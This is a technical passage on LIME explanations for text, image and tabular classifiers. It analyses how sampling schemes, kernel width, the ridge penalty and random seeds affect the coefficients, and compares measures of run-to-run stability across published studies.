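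The choice of weights matters. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier presentation of the method, considered whether any reasonable weighting would give similar results and found that LIME's exponential kernel assigns non-linear effects to features quite differently.

Local accuracy is a useful constraint, but it doesn't make Kernel SHAP local in LIME's sense. Kernel SHAP gives an input with 49 of its 50 features removed the same weight as an input with one removed, although the first consists almost entirely of replacement values. Such inputs are also the least like the classifier's training data. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a mask as the average prediction over the values that the missing features might take, given the ones that remain. Filling in one fixed value is a shortcut, which they justify by assuming that the features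 are independent and the classifier is linear, but neither assumption holds for image classifiers. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the correctness of Kernel SHAP likewise depends on how the user defines the output for a masked input.

Kernel SHAP must also evaluate every possible mask for its scores to equal Shapley values. For all but the shortest inputs, it has to use a sample of masks instead, so its scores vary between runs, as LIME's do.

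### Stratified sampling for images

In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) studied how coin-flip sampling affects explanations of a real network. They explained ResNet-50's classification of a photograph of a hyena, to which the network gave a probability of 99.46%. They tuned quickshift to divide the photograph into 50, 100, 150 and then 200 superpixels, and filled removed regions with their mean colour. For each segmentation, they averaged ten runs of 1,000 samples.

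With 50 superpixels, the network's outputs varied enough for LIME to pick out the important regions. As the number of superpixels rose, the outputs became nearly uniform and the coefficients became small and similar. This happened because the network could hardly recognise the hyena with half of the regions removed, and with finer segmentation, more of the samples removed close to half.

The spread of outputs also depends on what replaces the removed regions. For a photograph of an indigo bunting divided into 84 superpixels, the outputs covered the whole range when the removed regions were filled with black, but bunched together when they were filled with their mean colour. A sampling scheme that works with one fill may therefore fail with another.

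Rashid and colleagues used two measures to describe the problem. Range coverage is the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the sampled outputs, divided by the output for the original image. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the superpixels' coefficients divided by their mean, so it is close to zero if all regions score about the same.

They also pointed out that LIME takes most of its samples from the masks with the least Shapley weight. Individually, half-full masks do have the least weight, because there are so many of them, but the total weight is the same for every mask size. Coin flips therefore oversample the middle sizes relative to Shapley values, but those sizes are no less important than the others.

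Their remedy is to draw each LIME mask by picking q at random between 0 and 1, then keeping each superpixel with probability q. This approach is based on Guillermo Owen's 1972 formula for the Shapley value. It makes every number of kept superpixels from 0 to d equally likely, so it is almost the same as the scheme LIME already uses for text.

To prevent the extra samples at the extremes from changing the result, the method multiplies LIME's usual weight for a sample that keeps s regions by

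(d + 1) · C(d, s) / 2^d

This factor is the probability of keeping s regions under coin flips divided by the probability under the new scheme. With 50 regions, it is 5.7 for a sample that keeps 25 and 0.0005 for a sample that keeps 40. Nearly complete images are now common among the samples but have very little weight in the fit, and LIME's distance weights offset only a small part of this reduction.

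For the main test, Rashid and colleagues took the first 150 images of an ImageNet dataset for locating objects. They searched for quickshift settings that gave 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels per image, and ran both versions of LIME ten times on each segmentation with 1,000 samples. Stratified sampling covered the range of outputs well. With coin flips, coverage was low for some images, and those images also tended to have nearly uniform coefficients. R² was higher on average with stratified sampling, although each version's R² was calculated on its own set of altered images. On the hyena image, stratified sampling highlighted much the same spot at all four levels of segmentation. Where coin flips already produced varied outputs, the two versions gave similar explanations.

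This is convincing evidence that coin flips can leave LIME with too little information to fit, but the evidence that the explanations improve is weaker. A higher coefficient of variation means that the scores differ more from one another, and random error also makes them differ more. The experiments did not measure whether the ten runs agreed, or whether removing the highlighted regions changed the prediction. The consistent spot on the hyena suggests that the extra variation is not all noise, but it comes from a single photograph.

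The adjustment also limits what the method can achieve, because it restores the proportions of coin flips and so leaves the limit explanation unchanged. Stratified sampling can make that explanation easier to estimate, since the sample includes images that the network still recognises, but the coefficients measure effects in images with about half their regions removed. In the example of the animal in 40 regions, the limit is 0.0001 per region with or without stratified sampling.

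Rashid and colleagues mention two alternatives they did not test. One fits a separate regression for each number of kept regions and averages the coefficients. The other gives every number of kept regions equal weight, which amounts to dropping the adjustment. This makes no difference if a region's effect doesn't depend on how many others are missing. For the animal in 40 regions, it would raise each coefficient from 0.0001 to about 0.025, which is also the Shapley value.

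## Kernel width and the features that are reported

Most of the calculations in the previous section ignored LIME's distance weights. The kernel width ν controls these weights. Changing it can change the size, order and even the signs of the coefficients, although the samples and the classifier's outputs stay the same.

### How the weight depends on the width

LIME measures how far a mask is from the original input by cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If a mask removes a share t of the features, its distance from the all-ones mask is 1 − √(1 − t). This is 0 when nothing is missing and 1 when everything is. A bell-shaped function then turns the distance into a weight:

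π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²))

The default width is 0.25 for both text and images. The default setting in the text software is 25 because the software multiplies the distance by 100. Entering 0.25 there gives ν = 0.0025. In a text of 50 distinct words, a sample missing one word then has a weight of only 0.0003.

| Share of features removed | Weight at ν = 0.1 | Weight at ν = 0.25 (default) | Weight at ν = 1 |
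|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 36% | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 64% | 0.0003 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.02 | 0.79 |

As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, a perturbed sample's weight depends only on how many features are missing. Deleting "the" from a review therefore lowers the weight as much as deleting "terrible", and removing a superpixel that covers half a photograph lowers it as much as removing one that covers a corner.

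The default width affects images and text very differently because LIME draws their masks differently. In an image with 50 superpixels, 97% of the samples have 18 to 32 of them masked (36% to 64%), so their weights lie between 0.28 and 0.73. The kernel hardly separates near samples from far ones, and it raises the average share of superpixels kept only from 50% to about 52%. Finer segmentation narrows the range of weights, and with 200 superpixels more than 99% of them lie between 0.34 and 0.67.

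Text samples can lose any number of words with equal probability, so their distances from the original vary more than those of image samples, and the kernel gives them a wider range of weights. At the default width, the 36% of samples that lose the fewest words carry about 65% of the total weight, while the 36% that lose the most carry about 7%.

### The limit explanation at any width

The simple formulas for the limit explanation in earlier sections mostly assumed a very wide kernel. Mardaoui and Garreau also derived the limit for text at any width, and Garreau and Mardaoui did the same for images. Without the ridge penalty, it is the solution of a weighted least-squares problem over all possible masks:

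β = Σ⁻¹Γ

Here β contains the intercept and the d coefficients, and Γ is a list of d + 1 averages. One is the average over all samples of the sample's weight times the classifier's output. The others, one for each feature, are computed the same way, except that samples lacking the feature count as zero.

Σ is a square matrix that records the average weight of a sample, how much of that weight belongs to samples that keep a given feature, and how much belongs to samples that keep a given pair of features. Features that are often kept together would otherwise be credited with each other's effects, and multiplying by the inverse of Σ corrects for this. Σ contains only three different numbers because the masks are sampled the same way for every feature. With a very wide kernel, these are 1, 1/2 and 1/4 for images, and approximately 1, 1/2 and 1/3 for a long text.

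The full solution is hard to interpret, but the difference between two of its coefficients is simple:

βⱼ − βₖ = average output with j kept and k removed − average output with k kept and j removed

Both averages use the kernel weights. To rank two features, LIME therefore compares inputs that are missing one but not the other. With a narrow kernel, the comparison uses nearly complete inputs, while a wide kernel also includes inputs missing many features.

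The kernel width affects the limit only when features interact. Without interactions, as in the linear image model, the surrogate fits every sample exactly, whatever weights the kernel assigns.

### A coefficient that changes sign

Suppose a classifier scores a review of a skateboard video as z₁ × (m − 0.75), where z₁ is 1 if the word "sick" is present and 0 if not, and m is the share of the other words that are present. "Sick" raises the score, as slang for "excellent", when more than three quarters of the other words are present, and lowers it, as a complaint, when fewer are. The full review scores 0.25, and deleting "sick" reduces the score to 0, so the word contributes +0.25 to the score of the full review.

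With unlimited samples, a very narrow kernel also gives this answer, because the full input and the inputs that lack a single feature outweigh all the others. The surrogate has just enough coefficients to fit these inputs exactly. A very wide kernel with coin-flip masks gives the opposite answer. On average, half of the other features are present, so the average output is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 when feature 1 is present and 0 when it is absent. The coefficient of feature 1 is therefore −0.25.

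The table shows the limit at several widths for a text with many distinct words and for an image with 50 regions. The values at widths of 0.1 and 0.25 are approximate.

| Kernel width | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.17 |
| 0.25 (default) | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Very wide | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign changes at a width of about 0.13 for the text and about 0.04 for the image. At the default width, the feature would count against the prediction in both explanations, although removing it from the original input lowers the score.

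The text column follows from the previous section's average over keep rates q. The kernel multiplies the weights in that average, 6q(1 − q), by π, and a narrower kernel moves the average towards more complete texts. The average keep rate is 0.5 for a very wide kernel, 0.63 at the default width and 0.80 at a width of 0.1. At the default width, a text coefficient therefore describes a word's effect in a text that has typically lost more than a third of its other words. In a long text, changing the kernel width can change the coefficient's sign only if the word's effect changes sign as other words are removed.

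Mardaoui and Garreau found such a reversal when they plotted the coefficient of the word "came" in a review against the kernel width. The coefficient was negative at widths near 0.1 and positive above 0.2. At the default width, a user would conclude that "came" supported the prediction, but at less than half that width, they would conclude that the word opposed it. The plot covers only one word, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

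The width can also change the ranking without changing any signs. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.7 if a complaint contains "awful" or "dreadful", and adds 0.2 if it contains "late". For a long complaint with all three words, the limit coefficients are approximately:

| Kernel width | "awful" and "dreadful", each | "late" |
|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.26 | 0.20 |
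| Very wide | 0.35 | 0.20 |

An explanation limited to two words would report "awful" and "dreadful" at the default width. At a width of 0.1, it would report "late" and only one of the other two. Both results are defensible, because deleting "awful" alone does not change the output while "dreadful" remains, but deleting both lowers it by 0.7. The width determines which of these facts influences the explanation more.

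### When the kernel is too narrow

A narrow kernel is meant to keep an explanation local, but it can only reweight the samples that LIME has drawn. In a default image run with 50 regions, the random sample closest to the original typically lacks 14 of them. If the kernel gives weight only to images that lack two or three regions, LIME has almost no data to fit.

The ridge penalty stays the same when the sample weights shrink, so at some point a large coefficient adds more to the loss than missing every output does. The loss is then lowest when all the coefficients are close to zero.

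A detector for one region shows how quickly this happens. Its limit coefficient is 1 at every width, so any shortfall below 1 comes from the penalty. The table gives approximate values for 1,000 samples of an image with 50 regions. The middle column is the effective sample size, (Σπ)²/Σπ². By a common rule of thumb, this is the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information as the 1,000 weighted ones.

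| Kernel width | Effective sample size | Coefficient with the default penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (default) | 950 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.02 |

At a width of 0.05, a single sample, the original image, has almost all the weight. In the earlier image example, feature 1 had a positive coefficient only with a width below about 0.04 and unlimited samples. A default run would return a coefficient near zero.

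Text allows narrower kernels because the text scheme regularly produces samples with few deletions. At a width of 0.05, the 5,000 samples for a text of 50 distinct words have a total weight of about 550. The random samples in the image run have a total weight of about 0.06.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *Glime*, identify this combination of tiny weights and a fixed penalty as the main cause of LIME's instability. But their kernel falls much more steeply than the cosine kernel, so their calculated weights for a width of 0.25 do not apply to the formula above.

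Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) argue in *OptiLIME* that LIME should drop the ridge penalty, because ridge regression is meant for noisy data and LIME records the classifier's exact outputs. In their one-dimensional example, the penalty severely distorted the fit when the kernel width was small. But removing the penalty does not increase the number of samples with substantial weight. A linear model for an image with 50 regions has 51 coefficients to estimate, including the intercept, and if only a few samples have substantial weight, the fit depends almost entirely on them. The classifier's outputs also deviate from a linear model whenever features interact, and in a small sample these deviations affect the fit much as noise would.

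### A width that hides an important feature

A poorly chosen width can also remove an important feature from an explanation, even with plenty of samples. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved this in *Explaining the Explainer* for tabular data, where the input is a row of numbers such as a person's age and income. LIME divides each column into bins, four by default, and each interpretable feature records whether a sample's value falls in the same bin as the original value.

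They considered a linear model that multiplies column j by aⱼ, with samples drawn from a normal distribution. In the limit, their formula for the coefficient amounts to

βⱼ = aⱼ × (average value inside the original's bin − average value outside it)

where both averages use the kernel weights. The coefficient is zero if the two averages are equal, however large aⱼ is. This happens when the weighted samples are centred on the middle of the bin. The centre depends on the width. A very narrow kernel centres the weighted samples on the original value, and a very wide one centres them on the average of the whole column. If the middle of the bin lies between these two values, some width makes the coefficient vanish.

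Suppose a column has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the original value is 0.5. Its bin runs from 0 to 0.674, so the midpoint is 0.337. The weighted samples are centred on 0.5/(1 + ν²), which equals 0.337 when ν is about 0.69. At that width, LIME gives the column a coefficient of zero. The coefficient has the same sign as aⱼ at larger widths and the opposite sign at smaller ones, because at smaller widths more of the weighted samples outside the bin lie above it than below it, making the average outside the bin higher than the average inside.

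Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the effect using a model with ten input columns that computes 10x₁ − 10x₂ and does not use the other eight. At a kernel width of 1, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends equally on both. At a width of 0.53, x₂'s coefficient disappeared but x₁'s did not. They concluded that users should not rely much on the size of the coefficients.

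The proof does not transfer directly to text or images, which have no bins. It also uses the distance between the numbers themselves, whereas the default tabular software compares the masks. Garreau and von Luxburg expected both distances to behave similarly. For a linear model with independently sampled columns, however, changing the width cannot produce this cancellation with the software's distance, because all values within a bin get the same weight and neither average changes.

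In text and images, a coefficient can vanish when the feature's effect changes sign as other features are removed. This happened to "sick" at a width of about 0.13. The cause is different, but the reader still sees a score near zero for a feature that matters.

### Choosing a width

There is no generally accepted rule for choosing the width. Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled method and considered the default unsatisfactory in many respects. *Green LIME* (2025) still describes the choice as under discussion, and Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, call it challenging, especially with many features.

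OptiLIME lets the user choose a fidelity target instead of a kernel width. Visani and colleagues expected fidelity to fall as the kernel widens, because a straight line fits a curve worse over a larger neighbourhood. They expected repeatability to rise, because least squares estimates a slope more precisely when the weighted samples are more spread out. They found both trends in their one-dimensional example, a curve fitted to 20 points.

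The user sets a target for R², and OptiLIME looks for the largest width that still reaches it. Each width gets a score, which equals its R² if that is at or below the target and twice the target minus R² if it is above. With a target of 0.90, a width with an R² of 0.85 scores 0.85, one with 0.97 scores 0.83, and one with exactly 0.90 gets the maximum score, 0.90. An optimisation routine searches for the width with the highest score. In the one-dimensional example, it tried 20 random widths, then 40 that looked more promising.

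The main test used a model trained on data from 14,407 people to predict the risk of death using 79 clinical measurements. Visani and colleagues set the target at 0.9 and showed explanations for two people chosen at random. One more year of age raised the model's risk score by 3.56 for the 65-year-old but by only 0.79 for the 49-year-old. OptiLIME chose a slightly larger width for the older person. This suggests that the best width varies between inputs, but the comparison covers only two people, and the test did not check whether the explanations were correct.

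OptiLIME has not solved the problem for text or images. Its test data were tabular, and its target of 0.9 also needs justification. Fidelity may not follow the expected trend either. With the default penalty, a very narrow kernel produces coefficients near zero and a low R². Without the penalty, a surrogate with 51 parameters can exactly fit 51 or fewer samples, so R² can be high even if the coefficients are meaningless. Better repeatability also doesn't make a wide kernel correct. In the "sick" example, repeated runs with a very wide kernel would agree closely on −0.25.

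In *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME* (December 2025), Porcari, Breschi and Formentin objected that a fixed fidelity target imposes a rigid trade-off. Their method fits a surrogate at each candidate kernel width and scales its errors by their typical size. It then chooses the width with the lowest total penalty, which grows linearly rather than quadratically for large errors. Because of the scaling, the method favours a surrogate that is close on most samples and far off on a few over one that is slightly wrong everywhere.

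This removes the need for a target, but the final comparison weights every sample equally, however far it is from the original. For text and images, heavily damaged inputs would therefore affect the choice of the width that is meant to limit their influence. Porcari and colleagues designed the method for models of physical systems and tested it on a simulated rotating disk.

Until a better rule exists, it is safer to report the coefficients at several widths than to pick one. This takes little extra computation because the width affects only the final fit. LIME can query the classifier once and refit the surrogate to the same outputs at widths such as 0.1, 0.25 and 1. The effective sample size shows which of these widths leave enough samples for the fit. If a feature's coefficient hardly changes, the reader has little reason to worry about the width. If its sign or ranking changes, the change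 should be reported with the explanation.

Removing each feature on its own from the original input gives the limit of a very narrow kernel without random sampling. This takes d + 1 queries, or 51 for an image with 50 regions, and gives the exact effect of each removal. These effects miss duplicate evidence, such as "awful" and "dreadful", but they show whether a coefficient has the wrong sign for the input as it stands. For "sick", the single-removal effect is +0.25 and the default coefficient is −0.12, so the word's effect depends on its context.

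## How much explanations differ between runs

Two runs of LIME on the same input with the same settings draw different masks, so they fit the surrogate to different samples and return different coefficients. *Green LIME* lists this as the most frequent criticism of the method. Running LIME again reveals the variation, but refitting the surrogate at several kernel widths does not, because every fit uses the same samples. A short calculation gives the expected size of the variation.

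### The error of one coefficient

If an image explanation uses coin-flip masks and no distance weights, each region is present in about half of the n samples. In effect, least squares subtracts the other regions' estimated contributions from each output, then takes the region's coefficient as the difference between the average with the region present and the average with it absent. Within each of these two groups, the only variation left is in the residual, the part of the output that the linear surrogate cannot reproduce.

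Let σ be the standard deviation of the residuals. An average over n/2 samples has a variance of 2σ²/n, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 4σ²/n. The square root of this is the coefficient's standard error, its typical distance from the limit explanation in a single run:

SE ≈ 2σ/√n

If a classifier always returns the same output for the same input, the residuals come from interactions between features. If the output were an exact sum of a separate effect for each feature, σ would be zero. In the two-word example, the surrogate missed every output by 0.0125, so σ is 0.0125 and the standard error at n = 1,000 is 0.0008.

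For a real image network, a σ of about 0.1 is plausible. In the DSEG-LIME experiment, coefficients from 256 samples had a standard deviation of 0.010 to 0.012 between runs, which by this formula implies a σ of about 0.09.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the limit coefficients of two regions differ by 0.005. The two estimated coefficients have nearly independent errors, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either one, or 0.0089 at n = 1,000. The true difference is 0.56 standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a single run puts the two regions in the wrong order 29% of the time.

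| Samples | Standard error of a coefficient | Wrong order, true gap 0.005 | Wrong order, true gap 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0126 | 39% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.0063 | 29% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 0.0028 | 11% | almost never |
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 4% | almost never |

With a gap of 0.005, two runs of 1,000 samples would disagree about the order 41% of the time. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, so small gaps take far more samples to resolve than large ones.

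Text masks tend to keep or remove words together, so the words' separate effects are slightly harder to distinguish. For long texts, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 2.4σ/√n, provided the residuals are about equally large however many words are missing. But the software draws 5,000 samples for text by default, so with the same σ of 0.1 the standard error is 0.0035, compared with 0.0063 for a default image run. A default text run would rank two words whose effects differ by 0.005 in the wrong order about 15% of the time.

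### What makes the error larger

A poor linear fit raises σ, the standard deviation of the residuals. The variance of the residuals is the variance of the outputs times 1 − R², so a user can estimate the standard error from a single run. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and R² is 0.5, σ is about 0.21 and the standard error at n = 1,000 is 0.013.

R² alone does not predict whether runs will agree, however, because the error matters only relative to the coefficients and the gaps between them. In the document study by Telnoff and colleagues, quickshift had a higher R² than SLIC (0.39 compared with 0.22) but was much less repeatable. The earlier shape detector, which outputs 1 only if every region it needs is present, also illustrates this. With coin-flip masks and n = 1,000, its coefficients and their errors are as follows:

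| Regions needed together | Coefficient of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

Beyond three regions, the error falls as the detector needs more of them, but the coefficient falls faster. With ten regions, the error equals the coefficient. Only about one sample in 1,000 contains all ten, so the estimate depends on whether a run happens to draw one, and some runs would find nothing.

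Explanations differ more between runs when there are more features, partly because finer segmentation spreads the same evidence over more coefficients. If the output is a sum of regional effects and each region is split into four similar parts, the coefficients and the gaps between them shrink to about a quarter of their previous size. With the same σ, ranking the regions equally reliably then takes 16 times as many samples. There are also more pairs of regions that can be ranked in the wrong order, 19,900 with 200 regions compared with 1,225 with 50.

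The error also grows with the number of coefficients fitted. Replacing n with n − d − 1 in the formula roughly accounts for this. For 50 regions and 1,000 samples, the correction raises the error by less than 3%. *XAI-CLIP* used about 150 regions and as few as 200 samples, which gives 2σ/√49, about twice the uncorrected error. The ridge penalty would reduce this scatter, but it would do so by shrinking the coefficients towards zero.

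In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) used LIME to explain a credit-scoring model for tabular data with 100 input variables. LIME gave almost all the variables similarly low scores. When scores are that close, small random errors can change their order.

A narrower kernel raises the standard error because fewer samples get substantial weight. When samples are weighted, the effective sample size replaces n in the formula. In the earlier example with 50 regions and 1,000 samples, narrowing the kernel from the default width to 0.1 cut the effective sample size from about 950 to 250, which roughly doubles the standard error. A narrower kernel can also reduce σ, because the classifier may be closer to linear near the input, but in this example σ would have to fall by about half to offset the loss of samples.

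### The proved bounds

The formula above is a large-sample approximation. The text bound by Mardaoui and Garreau, mentioned earlier, is stricter and holds for every classifier with bounded output, and Garreau and Mardaoui proved a similar one for images. Both give a number of samples large enough to keep the whole list of coefficients within a distance ε of the limit explanation, except with probability η. For outputs between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the sufficient numbers are

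- text: d⁹ e^(10/ν²) log(8d/η) / ε²
- images: d⁷ e^(4/ν²) log(8d/η) / ε²

At the default width of 0.25, 1/ν² is 16, so the exponential factors are e¹⁶⁰ (about 3 × 10⁶⁹) for text and e⁶⁴ (about 6 × 10²⁷) for images. For an image with 50 regions, a distance of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 4 × 10⁴⁴ samples. With σ = 0.1, the approximate formula gives only about 20,000 samples to bring the typical distance for all 50 coefficients together down to 0.01.

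The bounds therefore guarantee that repeated runs converge, but they give no usable value of n. A wider kernel would not make them practical, since d⁷ alone is almost 10¹² for 50 regions. Garreau and Mardaoui think that the smaller exponents for images are an artefact of their proof, and they do not recommend drawing fewer samples for images.

### Ways to measure agreement

The standard error describes one coefficient, but users usually look at a ranked list of features. Most studies therefore run LIME several times and compare the lists. The similarity measure they use affects how repeatable the explanations seem.

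The simplest measure is the overlap of the top k features. If two runs share four of their top five, the overlap is 4/5 = 0.8. Some papers instead use the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the four shared features by the six that appear in either list and gives 0.67. Both measures ignore order within the top k and count a swap between the fifth and sixth features as a change even if their coefficients are almost identical.

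Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order. If feature j's rank differs by Dⱼ between two runs, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σⱼ Dⱼ² / (d(d² − 1))

It counts every position equally, although most readers look only at the top. The table compares the two measures for an explanation with 50 features.

| Difference between the two runs | Top-5 overlap | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Top five in reverse order, the rest unchanged | 5 of 5 | 0.998 |
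| Top five unchanged, the rest in random order | 5 of 5 | about 0.27 |
| Fifth and sixth features swapped | 4 of 5 | 0.9999 |
| Every coefficient halved | 5 of 5 | 1 |

The second row matters most in practice. Many words and regions have coefficients close to zero, and sampling error changes their order between runs, so a low correlation may come entirely from features that nobody would report. Ranking by absolute value also misses changes of sign, since a feature whose coefficient changes from +0.2 to −0.2 keeps the same rank.

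Kendall's W extends rank correlation to any number of runs. It compares the spread of the features' total ranks over m runs with the largest spread possible. W is 1 if every run gives the same order and averages 1/m if the orders are unrelated, so the same W can indicate different levels of agreement for different numbers of runs. With two runs, a W of 0.5 means no agreement beyond chance. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of runs is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), so the W of 0.889 that Lindl and colleagues found for plain LIME over ten runs corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88. They calculated W only for the ten superpixels with the largest average scores, which excludes the low-scoring superpixels whose order changes between runs.

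Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, say that a good measure of similarity between explanations should give more weight to changes near the top of the list, take account of the size of the coefficients, and work for lists that contain different features. They chose rank-biased overlap, which compares the first feature of each list, then the first two, then the first three and so on, giving less weight to each further step. Reordering the features near the bottom therefore has little effect on the score. But in its standard form the measure uses only the order of the features, so the score would not change if every coefficient halved.

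Visani and colleagues use separate indices to measure the stability of the choice of features and of their coefficients. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of reported features that two runs have in common. If three runs each report five features, and the three pairs of runs share five, four and four features, the VSI is (1 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.87. A high VSI can arise by chance when LIME reports most of the features. Two random choices of ten words share 83% of their words on average if the text has twelve words, compared with 20% if it has fifty.

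The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether the runs that report a feature give it compatible coefficients. It uses a formula for the variance of weighted ridge coefficients to build a confidence interval around each coefficient, then compares the intervals from different runs. A low CSI means that the coefficients differ by more than their confidence intervals can account for, but coefficients can differ widely and still have a high CSI if their intervals are wide. If the variance formula is right, two 95% intervals for the same coefficient overlap about 99% of the time, whether each run uses 100 samples or 100,000.

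The variance formula can also understate uncertainty when the kernel is narrow. It assumes that a sample's error variance is inversely proportional to its kernel weight. If the residuals are in fact equally large on all samples, the formula gives a standard error of about 2σ/√n at every kernel width, although the true standard error depends on the effective sample size. With an effective sample size of 250 out of 1,000, the intervals are half as wide as they should be, so CSI would overstate the disagreement between runs. Visani and colleagues later used both indices to measure repeatability in *OptiLIME*.

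### How far down the list the order holds

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, proposed a measure in August 2026 that answers a more practical question, namely how many of the top features have a reliable order. They call it k-stability. The user runs the explanation method many times, 50 in their experiments, and estimates the distribution of each feature's score. For two features with distributions p and q, the distance between them is

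D(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The features are ranked by average score, and k is the largest number for which every pair of features in the top k is at least 0.9 apart.

If the scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation s, the distance depends only on the gap between their averages divided by s. A distance of 0.9 requires a gap of about 2.7s. With that gap, a single run would rank the two features in the wrong order about 3% of the time. Reaching that distance takes about 11,400 samples in the earlier example, where σ = 0.1 and the gap is 0.005, and about 114 if the gap is 0.05.

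A single close pair near the top can make k very small. If the first two features are almost tied but both are far ahead of the third, k is 1, even though every run would report the same two features first. If the limit coefficients are exactly equal, no number of samples can separate them. Conti and colleagues therefore also test whether the top k features as a group are separate from the rest, regardless of their order within the group. For LIME on a dataset about customers leaving a company, the top six formed a separate group in about 60% of cases and the top four in only about 30%, so reporting six features would be more repeatable than reporting four.

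Conti and colleagues tested four tabular datasets with 50 inputs each. With a random forest as the classifier, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's for 74% to 100% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's for 0% to 36%. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores were nearly identical in every run. This can happen when an input has few features and the sample covers most of the possible masks. The result may therefore not carry over to longer texts or finely segmented images. They also note that arbitrary scores could get the highest possible k if they were the same in every run.

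### Image explanations with different seeds

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so changing it gives a new set of masks. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) tested how LIME and six other explanation methods respond to settings such as the seed. They used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four networks all classified correctly. The networks were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist small adversarial changes to the pixels.

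For LIME, each photograph was divided into 50 SLIC superpixels, and the heatmap made with seed 0 was compared with those for seeds 1 to 4. One measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for identical images. Each heatmap was also scored in several ways, including the localisation error, which measures how poorly the highlighted area matches the labelled object, and the insertion test described earlier for documents. The last two columns give the average score, followed by the typical standard deviation for one photograph when only the seed changes.

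| Network | Similarity between seeds (SSIM) | Localisation error | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.59 | 0.33 ± 0.15 | 0.58 ± 0.05 |
| GoogLeNet, adversarially trained | 0.71 | 0.33 ± 0.10 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.67 | 0.33 ± 0.14 | 0.45 ± 0.04 |

The heatmaps clearly changed with the random seed. For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of the localisation error was more than half the average error, so the same photograph could get a good or a bad explanation by chance. The insertion scores varied much less. The low SSIM values may slightly exaggerate the problem, because Bansal and colleagues divided each heatmap by its largest absolute value, which means an error in one coefficient can change the brightness of the whole map.

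The same explanations were highly similar by another measure, which compares the directions of edges in the heatmaps. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the superpixel borders, which were the same in every run. A measure that responds mainly to the borders detects little of the change in the scores inside them.

Bansal and colleagues found that adversarial training raised SSIM but did not make LIME more repeatable on all three of their measures. They suggest that adversarially trained networks learn to resist small changes to pixels but not the removal of whole superpixels. They also compared heatmaps from 500 and 1,000 samples and found that LIME was sensitive to the number of samples, n. Apart from the small effect of the ridge penalty, changing n does not change the limit explanation, so the difference between these heatmaps is also mostly sampling error.

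When Bansal and colleagues averaged the scores of all the photographs for each seed, the averages hardly differed between seeds, despite this variation in individual scores. This is expected because errors on individual photographs cancel out. If an insertion score varies by 0.042 for one photograph and the errors are independent, the average over 1,735 photographs varies by only 0.042/√1,735, or about 0.001. A method's average benchmark score can therefore be very precise even when its individual explanations are unreliable.

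The same effect also complicates their finding that changing the number of superpixels changed the average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed. A different number of superpixels can shift the scores of many photographs in the same direction, and that shift remains after averaging. The ratio therefore applies to dataset averages and greatly understates how much the seed matters to someone reading a single explanation.

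### Text explanations with different sample sizes

Burger and colleagues measured how much LIME's text explanations differ for the same text and classifier. They trained the transformer classifiers BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on three text datasets: GB, S2D and IMDB film reviews. For some of the texts, they generated explanations with sample sizes from 1,000 to 7,000 and compared each with one from the default 5,000 samples.

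| Dataset | Average similarity to the default run | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GB | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| S2D | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB | 71.5% | 67.3% |

Agreement was worst for the longest texts. On IMDB, explanations built from fewer than about 4,000 samples differed greatly even when the number of samples changed only slightly, while at larger sample sizes agreement levelled off. Burger and colleagues left the cause of the instability to later research, but sampling error would produce this pattern. Long reviews spread the evidence over more words, so the gaps between coefficients are smaller and it takes more samples to estimate them reliably.

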